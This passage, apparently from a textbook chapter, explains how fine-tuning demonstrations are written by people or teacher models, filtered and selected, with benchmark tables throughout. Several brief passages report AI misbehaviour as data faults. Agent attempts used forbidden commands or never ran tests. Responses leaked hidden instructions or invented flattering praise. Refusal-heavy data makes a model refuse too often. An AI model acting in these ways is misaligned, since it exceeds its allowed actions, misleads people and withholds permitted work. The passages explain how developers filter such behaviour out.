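Forum answers raise a different problem. People wrote them, often carefully and in reply to real questions, but not to show how an AI model should behave. LIMA, the small curated dataset discussed earlier, took many of its examples from question-and-answer forums.

A forum answer written by a person may still need a second person to turn it into a good demonstration. Suppose someone asks why their bread doesn't rise, and the best reply begins, "Same thing happened to me last winter. As Dave says above, check your yeast." Even if the advice is excellent, SFT on this reply would also make the model more likely to claim an experience that no model has had and to refer to a message that isn't in the prompt. Someone has to remove these parts or choose answers that don't contain them. It is also no longer certain that recent posts were written by people.

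Pęzik and colleagues had plenty of real Polish emails in their pretraining data. However, many had non-standard spelling and inconsistent punctuation, which made them poor examples of how the developers wanted a model to write.

### The case for human authors

The best reason to pay people to write completions is that they can demonstrate things existing models don't do well. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, no model followed instructions reliably enough to provide demonstrations for GPT-3. Developers now have many capable models to copy, so paying people makes sense mainly for languages and skills those models handle badly, and for developers whose licences prevent them from training on another company's output.

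In a Polish email, for example, the line after a greeting that ends in a comma should start with a lowercase letter, and there should be no comma between the closing phrase and the signature. English does the opposite in both cases. Pęzik and colleagues show an email in the style of GPT-4 that breaks these rules and opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds unnatural in Polish. A model fine-tuned on such completions would learn the same mistakes. Fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to teach their models the Polish conventions, but a later stage of training, which used people's preferences among responses from mostly English-trained models, brought some of the errors back.

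This evidence comes from the developers' observations. They did not train two copies of a model on equal numbers of human-written and synthetic Polish examples, so they cannot say how much human authorship contributed overall.

The developers tested their models on 600 questions about Polish history, culture and language, and SFT on the corpus alone helped little. Three of the four base models scored lower after it than their official chat versions. Mistral-Nemo, for example, scored 22.33, compared with 23.00 for its chat version. It scored 56.33 when the developers continued its pretraining on about 150 billion tokens before SFT, mostly to improve its Polish. The human-written demonstrations were useful for teaching conventions, but they could not supply the knowledge the models lacked.

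### Cost, consistency and expertise

Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary. At that rate, 10,000 short completions would cost $10,000 before any checking. Current demonstrations are often much longer. In Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, about 3,000 tokens per example count towards the loss, roughly 80 times the average length of the completions that InstructGPT's labellers wrote for their own prompts. Even with an unlimited budget, it would be hard to find enough people to write millions of examples this long.

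Difficult subjects also need specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. An example that took two hours would cost $300, and 10,000 of them would cost $3 million. A prompt paired with a finished financial model could be used as a demonstration, but developers can also use expert work to grade a language model's own attempts.

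The employment status of these workers is in dispute. In May 2025, a lawsuit in California accused Surge AI, a large labelling company, of wrongly treating its workers as independent contractors instead of employees.

Paying more doesn't guarantee consistency. Two experts may disagree about how long an answer should be, how much to hedge, or when to refuse, and the model is then trained on both. Detailed guidelines reduce these differences but also remove some of the variety that makes human writing attractive. Pęzik and colleagues note that their human authors had to learn the style people now expect from chatbots.

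Another human-written example also becomes less valuable as the model improves. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because it considered them too low in quality and variety, and got better results from a smaller set collected by its own vendors. Even then, models trained on data from different vendors performed very differently. Meta compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from a model trained on such data, and found that the model's were often just as good. It stopped at 27,540 annotations and put more of its labellers' time into comparing responses, since people can often recognise a better answer than they would have written themselves.

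## Completions written by models

Many developers now take most of their completions from models instead of people. The model that writes the completions is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

### From prompt to training example

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developers choose prompts, preferably ones whose answers they can check.
2. The teacher generates one or more completions for each prompt. It picks tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts differ.
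3. A program compares the final answer with a known one or runs software tests. If there is no single right answer, another model acts as judge.
4. The developers discard the completions that fail, which is rejection sampling. They often also discard some that pass but show bad habits.
5. The student trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

*Marathoner* (2026), which describes an agent for very long tasks, gives numbers for these steps. Its developers ran Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 53,000 synthetic tasks. Kimi attempted each task in three harnesses (programs that connect a model to its tools). About 41,000 of the 159,000 attempts (26%) passed every test, and the developers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on those attempts.

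In *OriGent* (2026), a project on hardware engineering, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash produced 8,607 passing attempts on 8,861 tasks (97%). These rates can't be used to rank the two teachers, because they also depend on how hard the tasks are and how many attempts each one gets. A low rate wastes computing and tends to leave mostly easier tasks in the dataset, so the student is trained on few examples of the hardest kind.

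A model's attempt at a task can pass every test and still be a poor training example. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a large open model, the chip company NVIDIA had other models fix real software faults. It then removed attempts that used forbidden commands to fetch code, repeatedly edited and tested without progress, left debugging statements in the final version, or never ran the tests. OriGent's developers also filtered individual steps, excluding from the loss 39,484 that contained no reasoning and 274 that contained more than 8,192 tokens of it.

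Ordinary chat replies can't be checked by running tests, so NVIDIA sampled several replies from GLM-5, another open model, and kept the one that its own reward model scored highest. GLM-5 also wrote the user's messages in later turns. Some of the earlier assistant replies in these conversations are deliberately mediocre, but only the last reply counts towards the loss. The student model is therefore trained to give a good reply after a poor one, which ordinary demonstrations seldom show.

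### Who the teacher is

The teacher is usually stronger than the student, as Kimi K3 was for Qwen3.5-9B. The student can then copy solutions that it would rarely have produced on its own.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the same model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* often used completions from older checkpoints of the same model, particularly where a response should draw on the model's own knowledge. A likely reason is that a stronger teacher knows more facts than the student. If the teacher correctly names the architect of an obscure church and the student has never seen that name, SFT teaches the student to produce a confident name whether or not it knows one. An older copy of the student has roughly the same knowledge, so training on its answers carries less of this risk.

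Some teachers are both related to the student and stronger than it. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which is about models for physical-world agents, the developers improved their model with RL and then had it attempt each prompt four times. They filtered the attempts down to about a million long reasoning traces and used these to train a fresh copy of the original pretrained model.

People can also correct a model's drafts. In *Up to 36x Speedup* (2026), a paper on extracting information from document images, one Qwen model described each image and another turned the description into labelled fields. People then checked the fields and corrected mistakes. This saves money when checking is quicker than writing, though a tired reviewer may accept a draft that is plausible but wrong.

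### From Alpaca to DeepSeek-R1

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is a form of distillation. It became popular for chatbots in March 2023, when researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta that they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote both the prompts and the completions through a simplified form of Self-Instruct, and the data cost under $500. In the researchers' own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca also made up facts, and the procedure included no check on whether the teacher's answers were true.

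The practice of checking completions before training on them came from another line of work. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. DeepSeek used a similar method on a much larger scale for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. It used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 reasoning traces from a partly trained version of R1, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

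DeepSeek used this set to train R1 itself and to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which received no RL. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while a base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale RL scored 47.0%. At least in this comparison, a small model gained more from training on a strong model's traces than from RL.

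### What open models train on in 2026

NVIDIA's description of its data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is unusually detailed. These are the largest groups for which it gives a size:

| Kind of example | Number | Source of the completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, excluding proofs | 3.7 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 and its variant V3.2-Speciale |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Hardware design code | 1.2 million | Designs from open-source repositories |
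| Command-line tasks | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Safety | 135,000 | Models following a written policy; two-thirds are machine translations |
| Programs for graphics chips | 100,000 | Mainly DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B |

Together these come to about nine million examples. NVIDIA gives neither an overall total nor the share that people wrote. If people wrote all the hardware designs, their share is about 13% of the nine million. This is a rough estimate because the table leaves out chat, science, translation and several other kinds of data. Models turned those designs into demonstrations by writing specifications to match them, or by putting faults into working designs so that the original became the correct repair.

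People still contribute when models write the completions. For example, NVIDIA worked with data vendors to obtain questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, then had MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 do the searches and write the answers.

Other developers also rely heavily on models to write completions. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an SFT set of about 100,000 agent records averaging 45,000 tokens, or 4.5 billion tokens in all. Strong models carried out the tasks. The developers removed web research records that had wrong answers, very short histories or obvious guessing.

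Other developers also use NVIDIA's datasets to train their models, including *Motif 3*. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rebuilt the SFT mix of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano from its public parts and got about 14 million examples, some of them repeats.

Human annotation is easier to find where model-written data is scarce. For example, the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes Korean reasoning data that combines manually annotated material, such as mathematics competitions and qualification exams, with reasoning written by open models.

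Developers can keep the same prompts and have a different teacher model write new completions. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reused Ultra's problems but generated the mathematics and science answers with Kimi K3, the proofs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the competitive programming solutions with GLM-5.2. It also dropped every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens.

With the previous main teacher, reasoning scores had mostly levelled off after one pass through the data, but with Kimi K3 they kept rising over several passes. NVIDIA suspects that a smaller student needs longer to learn from Kimi's denser reasoning. The students also differed in size (550 billion parameters for Ultra, 120 billion for Super), so the change of teacher may not be the whole explanation. The newer report identifies the earlier teacher as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Ultra's own report names DeepSeek-V3.2.

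### A stronger teacher or a closer one

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared two teachers for the same student, Qwen2.5-7B. One was Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model. The other was Qwen2.5-7B itself after RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Each teacher attempted each of those problems up to 128 times, and the researchers kept one correct completion for each problem the teacher solved. This gave 15,607 examples from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the RL-tuned model.

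They trained the student for one epoch on each set and on five mixtures, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and on twelve others covering subjects such as science, medicine, planning and Chinese exams. The last column below averages their results, excluding two of the twelve, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | Mathematics | Twelve other benchmarks | Ten other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
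| None (base model) | 42.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, all from the RL-tuned model | 51.3 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 90% RL-tuned, 10% Qwen3-14B | 51.7 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 70% / 30% | 51.9 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, 50% / 50% | 51.1 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| SFT, 30% / 70% | 48.8 | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| SFT, 10% / 90% | 49.4 | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| SFT, all from Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Both teachers brought the student close to the RL score in mathematics. On the other subjects, data from the RL-tuned model transferred better than data from Qwen3-14B, and the 70/30 mixture did best.

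However, about two-thirds of the 3.8-point gap between the two teachers comes from MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, where the student trained on Qwen3-14B's completions scored 1.1 and 0.8. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so random guessing should give about 10. Scores near 1 suggest that the grading program couldn't extract the student's answers. Without these two benchmarks, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points. The 70/30 mixture still leads, but the others no longer rank by the share of completions from either teacher. Breaking the answer format is a real drawback of copying another model's style, but it doesn't show that the student reasons badly.

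Hou and colleagues then changed the number of examples. RL had used eight attempts per problem, while SFT had seen only one. They built larger sets to match:

- **Correct attempts:** 39,623 completions, as many correct ones as the model had produced during RL.
- **All attempts:** the same 39,623 plus 98,641 with wrong final answers, about 138,000 in all. The loss treats the wrong completions exactly like the correct ones.

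SFT on the correct attempts alone scored nearly as high as RL on the twelve general benchmarks. When SFT used all attempts from the RL-tuned teacher, it scored 43.7, compared with 43.8 for RL. A 90/10 mixture of the two teachers' attempts raised the SFT score to 44.4, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers trained only one model per setting, so this doesn't establish that SFT beat RL. SFT on the same number of completions from Qwen3-14B scored only 36.7, so more data did not make up for the difference in source.

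The set works well even though 71% of its answers are wrong. Hou and colleagues used two Qwen models to grade the steps in samples of the wrong completions. The models rated the steps as correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases, and a manual check of 200 labels from each found 3 and 15 mistakes. Replacing about 10,000 wrong completions with new correct ones left the general score almost unchanged, at 43.4, but this is a weak test because it changed only a tenth of the wrong completions.

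Another possible, simpler explanation is that training on both the right and the wrong attempts copies nearly all of the RL-tuned model's behaviour, so the copy should score about as well as the original. The best data in this experiment came from a model that had already been through RL. The results show that SFT can pass on what RL produced, which is useful for training a fresh model, but they don't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

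The larger sets contained more ways of solving problems. Another model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, and the RL-tuned set covered 101 of them with one completion per problem and 132 with eight. The student gave 108 correct MMLU-Pro answers using the rarer methods after training on the usual data, and 40 after training without completions that used those methods. Three passes over the 39,623 correct completions also did worse than one pass over the full set, though Kopiczko and colleagues found repetition more useful than new examples in some conditions.

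Hou and colleagues repeated the largest experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. Data from the RL-tuned model again beat data from Qwen3-14B, by 42.1 to 39.7. But the best mixture this time was 50/50, so probably no single ratio suits every model.

### Why closeness might matter

SFT makes its largest changes where the student assigns low probability to the demonstrated token. For example, suppose two correct solutions to the same problem are each 100 tokens long. In the first, which resembles the student's own writing, every token has probability 0.9, and the total loss is 10.5. In the second, written by a stronger teacher, 90 tokens have probability 0.9 and ten have probability 0.01. The total loss is 55.5, and those ten tokens account for 83% of it.

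If the ten tokens contain a new mathematical idea, this is what the developer wants. If they are just phrases that another model uses often, most of the training goes into copying a style, and the changes may damage other abilities. Yu and colleagues describe this risk and several remedies in their survey. Developers can mix the student's own correct solutions with the teacher's, have the student rewrite a reference solution in its own words, or have a stronger model correct only the faulty steps. They can also choose the teacher completion to which the student assigns the highest probability.

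A completion can also be too close to teach anything. If p(y) is the student's probability of writing completion y, then over all possible completions

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training on unfiltered samples of the student's own text therefore changes nothing on average, at least at the first step. If a check keeps only the completions that pass, the average becomes ∇log P, where P is the student's total probability of passing. The first update then directly raises the pass rate. All the new information comes from the check. A stronger teacher can supply what this method can't, namely solutions that the student would almost never write, which may be why a mixture did best.

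Some developers now follow SFT with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the completions it is trained on and the teacher scores each token by log p_T − log p_S, the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then RL, and merging them into one model this way. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA started Super's specialist teachers from the same checkpoint as the student. On-policy distillation isn't SFT, because there is no fixed completion to copy, but it relies on a similar closeness between teacher and student.

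It is still uncertain how much closeness matters. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) compares a larger teacher's traces with self-generated ones on two coding benchmarks, measuring the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. With ordinary sampling, using the larger teacher's traces instead of self-generated ones raised this share from 5.8% to 13.4%. With two methods that look for deliberately different strategies, the same change lowered it from 20.1% to 17.8% and from 22.8% to 17.7%. In the Nemotron family, though, the larger teacher helped with both methods. The researchers suggest that the two Nemotron models may reason more alike, which would fit the closeness explanation, but they did not test this.

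Hou and colleagues' teachers differed in size, age and training as well as in closeness to the student. A cleaner experiment would use equally strong teachers whose completions differ in how probable they are under the student model.

### Errors, sameness and the teacher's limits

A student model can learn its teacher's faults. Tests catch many wrong answers in mathematics and code, but they don't catch a slanted political opinion or a flattering tone, and they can miss bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. A model used as a judge may have the same faults as the teacher and so miss them. Discussing translations it made for pretraining, NVIDIA acknowledges that a model may favour its own output when judging it.

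Targeted filters help with known problems. Beam's developers removed responses that leaked hidden instructions, switched into other languages, or guessed at current information instead of admitting the model lacked it. But developers can only filter for faults they have thought of, and a teacher model can pass on some traits even through text that looks harmless. A single teacher may also repeat the same mistake in a million examples, whereas a hundred human labellers will make different ones.

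Using one teacher also reduces variety. Several completions per prompt help, as Hou and colleagues' count of methods shows, and so do several teachers. NVIDIA used models from at least five families for Ultra. But these models probably learned from much of the same web text, and perhaps from one another's outputs, so their completions vary less than the work of five unrelated writers would.

Whether the teacher's ability limits the student's depends partly on how the completions are filtered, because a filter can let the student train on the teacher's best work instead of its average work. A teacher that solves a problem in 25% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time, and the filter keeps only the successes. For programs that run on graphics chips, NVIDIA generated several versions of each program, rejected the incorrect ones and kept the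 fastest of the rest.

Rejection sampling can't provide a solution that the teacher never generates. Even with up to 128 attempts, Qwen3-14B solved only about 90% of Hou and colleagues' problems. For the rest, developers need a better teacher, further RL or a human expert.

### Permission to use the outputs

The companies behind the strongest closed models generally forbid customers from using their outputs to train competing models. Databricks asked its employees to write examples because of OpenAI's version of this rule. Most developers of open models avoid the problem by choosing teacher models with downloadable weights and more permissive licences, but Olmo 3's developers used GPT-4.1.

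Open licences can also set conditions that still apply when the data is reused. *EngGPT2* (2026) used a synthetic dataset from NVIDIA that Qwen and DeepSeek models had helped to write. Anyone who trains a model on that dataset and distributes the model has to follow the redistribution and usage terms of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. When NVIDIA adopted a public set of more than 97,000 research-agent records for Ultra, it kept only about 21,700, after removing those whose sources were not cleared for commercial use.

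The disputes became more serious in February 2026. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, such as when a company makes smaller versions of its own models, but says these companies took the outputs without permission and evaded its limits on access. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the companies are its competitors.

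NVIDIA has used open models from all three accused companies as teachers. If the accusations are correct, some completions in American open datasets may derive indirectly from Claude's outputs, even though the people using those datasets never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

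## What makes a demonstration good

Whoever writes the completions, some demonstrations are better to train on than others, and developers often have more of them than they want to use. They usually call the better ones "high-quality", but the term covers at least five properties:

- **Correctness:** the facts, reasoning and code in the completion are right.
- **Fit to the prompt:** the completion does what the prompt asks, using only information that the model could have.
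- **Consistent style:** its tone, layout and general approach resemble those of the other completions.
- **Difficulty:** the base model could not easily have produced it already.
- **Contribution to the set:** it teaches something that the other examples don't.

A reader can judge correctness and fit from a single example. Difficulty depends on the model, while consistency and contribution depend on the rest of the dataset.

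These properties can conflict. Suppose a prompt says, "What is 15% of 80? Reply with just the number." The completion "12" is correct and fits the prompt, but if every other completion in the set includes working, its style is inconsistent with theirs. The example is also easy and adds almost nothing to a set with a thousand percentage questions. A proof of an obscure theorem would be harder and add more, but a reviewer would be more likely to miss a mistake in it. Hou and colleagues found that correctness matters less in some data, using reasoning traces that mostly had sound steps but ended in wrong answers.

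### Correct answers or uniform ones

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, measured what happens when correctness and consistency don't occur together. They divided style into linguistic form, such as sentence structure and bullet points, and "instructional surprisal", or how unexpected an answer's content is. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 consistently suggested common ones like merge sort, while people's answers varied more and included the notoriously slow Stooge sort.

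The researchers took human answers to 407 prompts from LIMA and 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange. Chat models then answered the same prompts without seeing the human answers, and GPT-4 rated the correctness of 100 examples from each set. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the LIMA prompts and Code Llama 7B on the coding questions.

| Who wrote the completions | Correctness, LIMA prompts | Win rate against GPT-4 | Correctness, coding | Coding problems solved at first attempt |
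|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.14 | 1.93% | 3.70 | 26.56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.16 | 5.67% | 3.45 | 31.00% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.22 | 6.25% | 2.71 | 30.89% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 3.48 | 6.22% | 1.70 | 26.42% |

On the LIMA prompts, Llama-2-13B's answers were less correct than people's but more uniform, and the model trained on them won about three times as often as the one trained on people's answers. In coding, Llama-2-13B made so many errors that they cancelled the advantage of uniformity. Llama-2-70B's code was also less correct than people's, but it was better training data.

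The judge for the win rates was another Llama chat model, which may have favoured answers written the way chat models write. The coding results are more reliable because they come from running the programs, but they don't isolate the effect of uniformity either. Completions from a chat model may also be closer to what the base model would have written, which could make them easier to learn from.

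When GPT-3.5 rewrote the human answers but kept their content, the results fell in between, at 3.64% and 29.82%, so changing only the wording gave part of the gain.

### Checks on the whole dataset

OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning includes several checks that reveal problems a reader could miss when looking at one example at a time.

Developers should compare how often the completions are refusals with how often the finished model should refuse. If 60% of the completions are "I cannot answer this" but only 5% of responses should be refusals in use, the model will probably refuse too often, even if every refusal in the data is right for its prompt. When the model can't distinguish the prompts that should be refused, the loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is its probability of refusing. This loss is lowest at p = 0.6. The imbalance does less harm if the prompts that should be refused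 are easy to recognise.

Another check is whether the people who wrote the data agree. OpenAI warns that if they agree on only 70% of the snippets to extract from a text, the model is unlikely to do better. A model could still exceed that figure if the disagreements are random slips. For example, if each writer picks the right snippet 84% of the time, two writers agree on about 70% of snippets (0.84 × 0.84), but a model that learns the usual choice could be right more often than either of them. If the writers disagree about the task itself, such as whether "Ltd" is part of a company's name, more examples won't help and the writers need clearer instructions.

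The prompt should also contain all the information that the completion uses. OpenAI gives the example of a model that compliments users on their personal traits. If the training completions praise traits that the conversation never mentions, the model may learn to invent traits. This can happen even if the praise is true of the person the writer had in mind, because nothing in the prompt supports it.

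OpenAI also recommends keeping training examples in the same format as the inputs and outputs expected in use, and adding examples that target what the model still does badly. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated version of the second step. The model answered a set of questions, and a judge model compared its answers with reference answers and listed the missing skills behind each failure. The developers used these lists to choose mathematics and coding examples. Training on 512,000 examples chosen this way gave an average score 1.5 points higher than training on the same number drawn uniformly from the same pool.

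### How automatic selection works

Reading every example in a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to score and select examples automatically.

**Scores from a model.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca completions from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Three people then compared answers to 160 prompts from 13-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered and original sets. They preferred the answer from the model trained on the filtered set 63 times and the other model's answer 33 times, with 64 ties. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.78 when trained on the filtered set, 36.93 on a random set of the same size and 40.86 on all the data. The filter therefore did better than random selection, but it also removed examples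 that helped on this test.

**Length.** *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-7B trained on these won 67.7% of comparisons and lost 15.8% against the same model trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest. Against the same model trained on LIMA, whose examples people had selected by hand, it won 46.3% and lost 28.3%. Most of the longest examples had a ChatGPT score of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them.

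Judges often prefer longer answers, which may explain part of the advantage that the model trained on the longest examples had over the AlpaGasus-style model. Its answers averaged 225 tokens, compared with 100 for the AlpaGasus-style model. Length can't explain much of the result against the LIMA model, whose answers averaged 212 tokens. With the larger Llama-2-13B, however, the model trained on the longest examples lost 44.3% of comparisons with the LIMA model and won 36.2%.

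**Difficulty.** The Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score is the model's average loss on a completion when it sees the prompt, divided by its loss when it doesn't. If the loss is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.0 with it, the score is 0.5. If the prompt lowers the loss only to 1.8, the score is 0.9. A higher score is meant to indicate a harder, and therefore more useful, example, but the score can also be high because the completion doesn't answer the prompt.

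**Similarity to target tasks.** Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, refined a method called representation-based data similarity (RDS) and named their version RDS+. It needs a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the tasks that the finished model should do well. The method works as follows:

1. The base model reads every target example and every candidate. For each one, the software averages the last layer's internal values over the tokens, weighted by position, to get a single vector.
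2. It computes the cosine similarity between each target vector and each candidate vector, which is highest when they point in the same direction.
3. The target examples take turns. Each adds the most similar candidate that is still available, until the training set is full.

Taking turns prevents one target example with many close matches from filling the whole set.

### Against random selection

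Drawing a random sample from a large pool takes almost no effort and roughly preserves the pool's mix of examples. A selection method that takes more effort should therefore be used only if it gives better results.

Beating the full pool is weaker evidence that a selection method works than beating a random subset, because random subsets sometimes beat the full pool too. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selected subsets with 10% of the data beat the full data on nearly every test. But in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), training one model on 10,000 random examples gave better scores than training it on the full pool, for all three pools tested. With another model, the random examples gave worse scores for all three. The pools contained 52,000 to 100,000 examples, and the scores were averages over five runs.

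*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six data selection methods with five random draws, using 10,000 examples each time. The two pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million mostly synthetic examples from 16 sources, and more than 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

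| Base model and pool | Five random draws | Worst of six methods | Best of six methods | Longest examples | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.04–59.26 | 54.02 | 59.58 | 58.20 | 59.73 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.52–59.55 | 53.81 | 60.50 | 58.58 | 61.65 |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.64–54.01 | 47.59 | 53.45 | 56.23 | 57.17 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.79–54.35 | 51.15 | 54.59 | 55.51 | 54.58 |

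None of the six methods clearly and consistently beat the random draws. The best method in each row was designed to make the set varied, while the worst ones scored examples individually. Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no p-value below 0.30. However, the tests used only a handful of benchmark scores, which differ far more between benchmarks than between methods, so they were very unlikely to detect a one-point gain.

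For the "longest examples" column, the researchers grouped the pool into clusters of similar examples and chose from each cluster by length. This beat all five random draws for Llama3-8B but made no clear difference for Qwen2-7B, the stronger base model. Choosing within clusters also improved one of the worst methods, which favours examples with a high loss. Its score for Llama3-8B on OpenHermes rose from 47.59 to 52.52, which is still within the range of the random draws.

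Smaller pools gave equally inconsistent results. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four pools, including Alpaca and Dolly, that each held 15,000 to 196,000 examples. They tested AlpaGasus, selection by length, the IFD-based method Cherry, and DEITA, which scores examples and then skips those too similar to ones it has already selected. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers. On Dolly, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

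How selection methods ranked also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive when Diddee and Ippolito averaged seven tests. With larger datasets, methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions.

The methods had still selected useful examples. Diddee and Ippolito drew another random sample after removing every example that any of the methods had chosen, and models trained on it usually did worse than the others. An ordinary random sample contains enough of the good examples to compete with the methods' selections.

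### What changes in a very large pool

Ivison and colleagues pooled the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open family of fine-tuned models, without the developers' usual trimming. The pool had 5.8 million examples, and they drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from it. They trained Llama 2 7B on selections from each pool and averaged its scores on seven tasks. The first two columns show results when each task had its own training set and model, and the last column shows results when one model was used for all seven.

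| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Similarity, using a small separate model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

With the larger pool, RDS+ improved by about four points while IFD and the highest-loss method got worse. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one. The most extreme scores tend to belong to odd or faulty examples, and a bigger pool has more of them. A similarity method like RDS+ benefits from a bigger pool because it contains closer matches to the target.

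The 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ also beat the mixture of the same size that Tülu 2's developers put together by hand, which scored 49.5.

RDS+ had an advantage over random selection because its target examples resembled the tests. When Ivison and colleagues used WildChat conversations as targets instead, its score fell to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. With targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, it scored 50.4. But with a newer pool from Tülu 3 and a newer base model, RDS+ scored 67.3 with Arena Hard targets, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with targets like the tests. How well a similarity method works therefore depends heavily on how well the target examples represent what users will ask.

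### Results from 2026

Even with good target examples, no similarity measure is best in every case. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) selected 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five tasks. With Tülu 2 data and Llama 2 7B, LESS was the best method on three tasks. It looks for candidates whose training updates would change the model in the same direction as updates on the target examples. RDS+ was best at school mathematics, but on some tasks its selections led to a higher loss on the target examples than random selections did. With a newer pool, RDS+ matched or beat LESS.

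The advantage over random selection generally shrank as the sets grew, partly because a larger selection has to include less similar examples. Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the advantage. One part of the bound shrinks as the set grows, but another depends on how different the pool is from the target task and doesn't shrink, so random selection may never catch up if the pool contains little relevant data.

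Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, studied why difficulty scores do so poorly. They sorted each training set into clusters and measured coverage, which is how closely a selection matched the full set's spread across those clusters. Across five difficulty scores and random selection, worse coverage went with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Random selection always had the best coverage.

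They then chose examples for coverage directly, by making as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one from each. On three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They also tried it on 50,000 examples from the much more varied Tülu 3 mixture:

| Test | Random, 5% | Coverage, 5% | Random, 25% | Coverage, 25% | All 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
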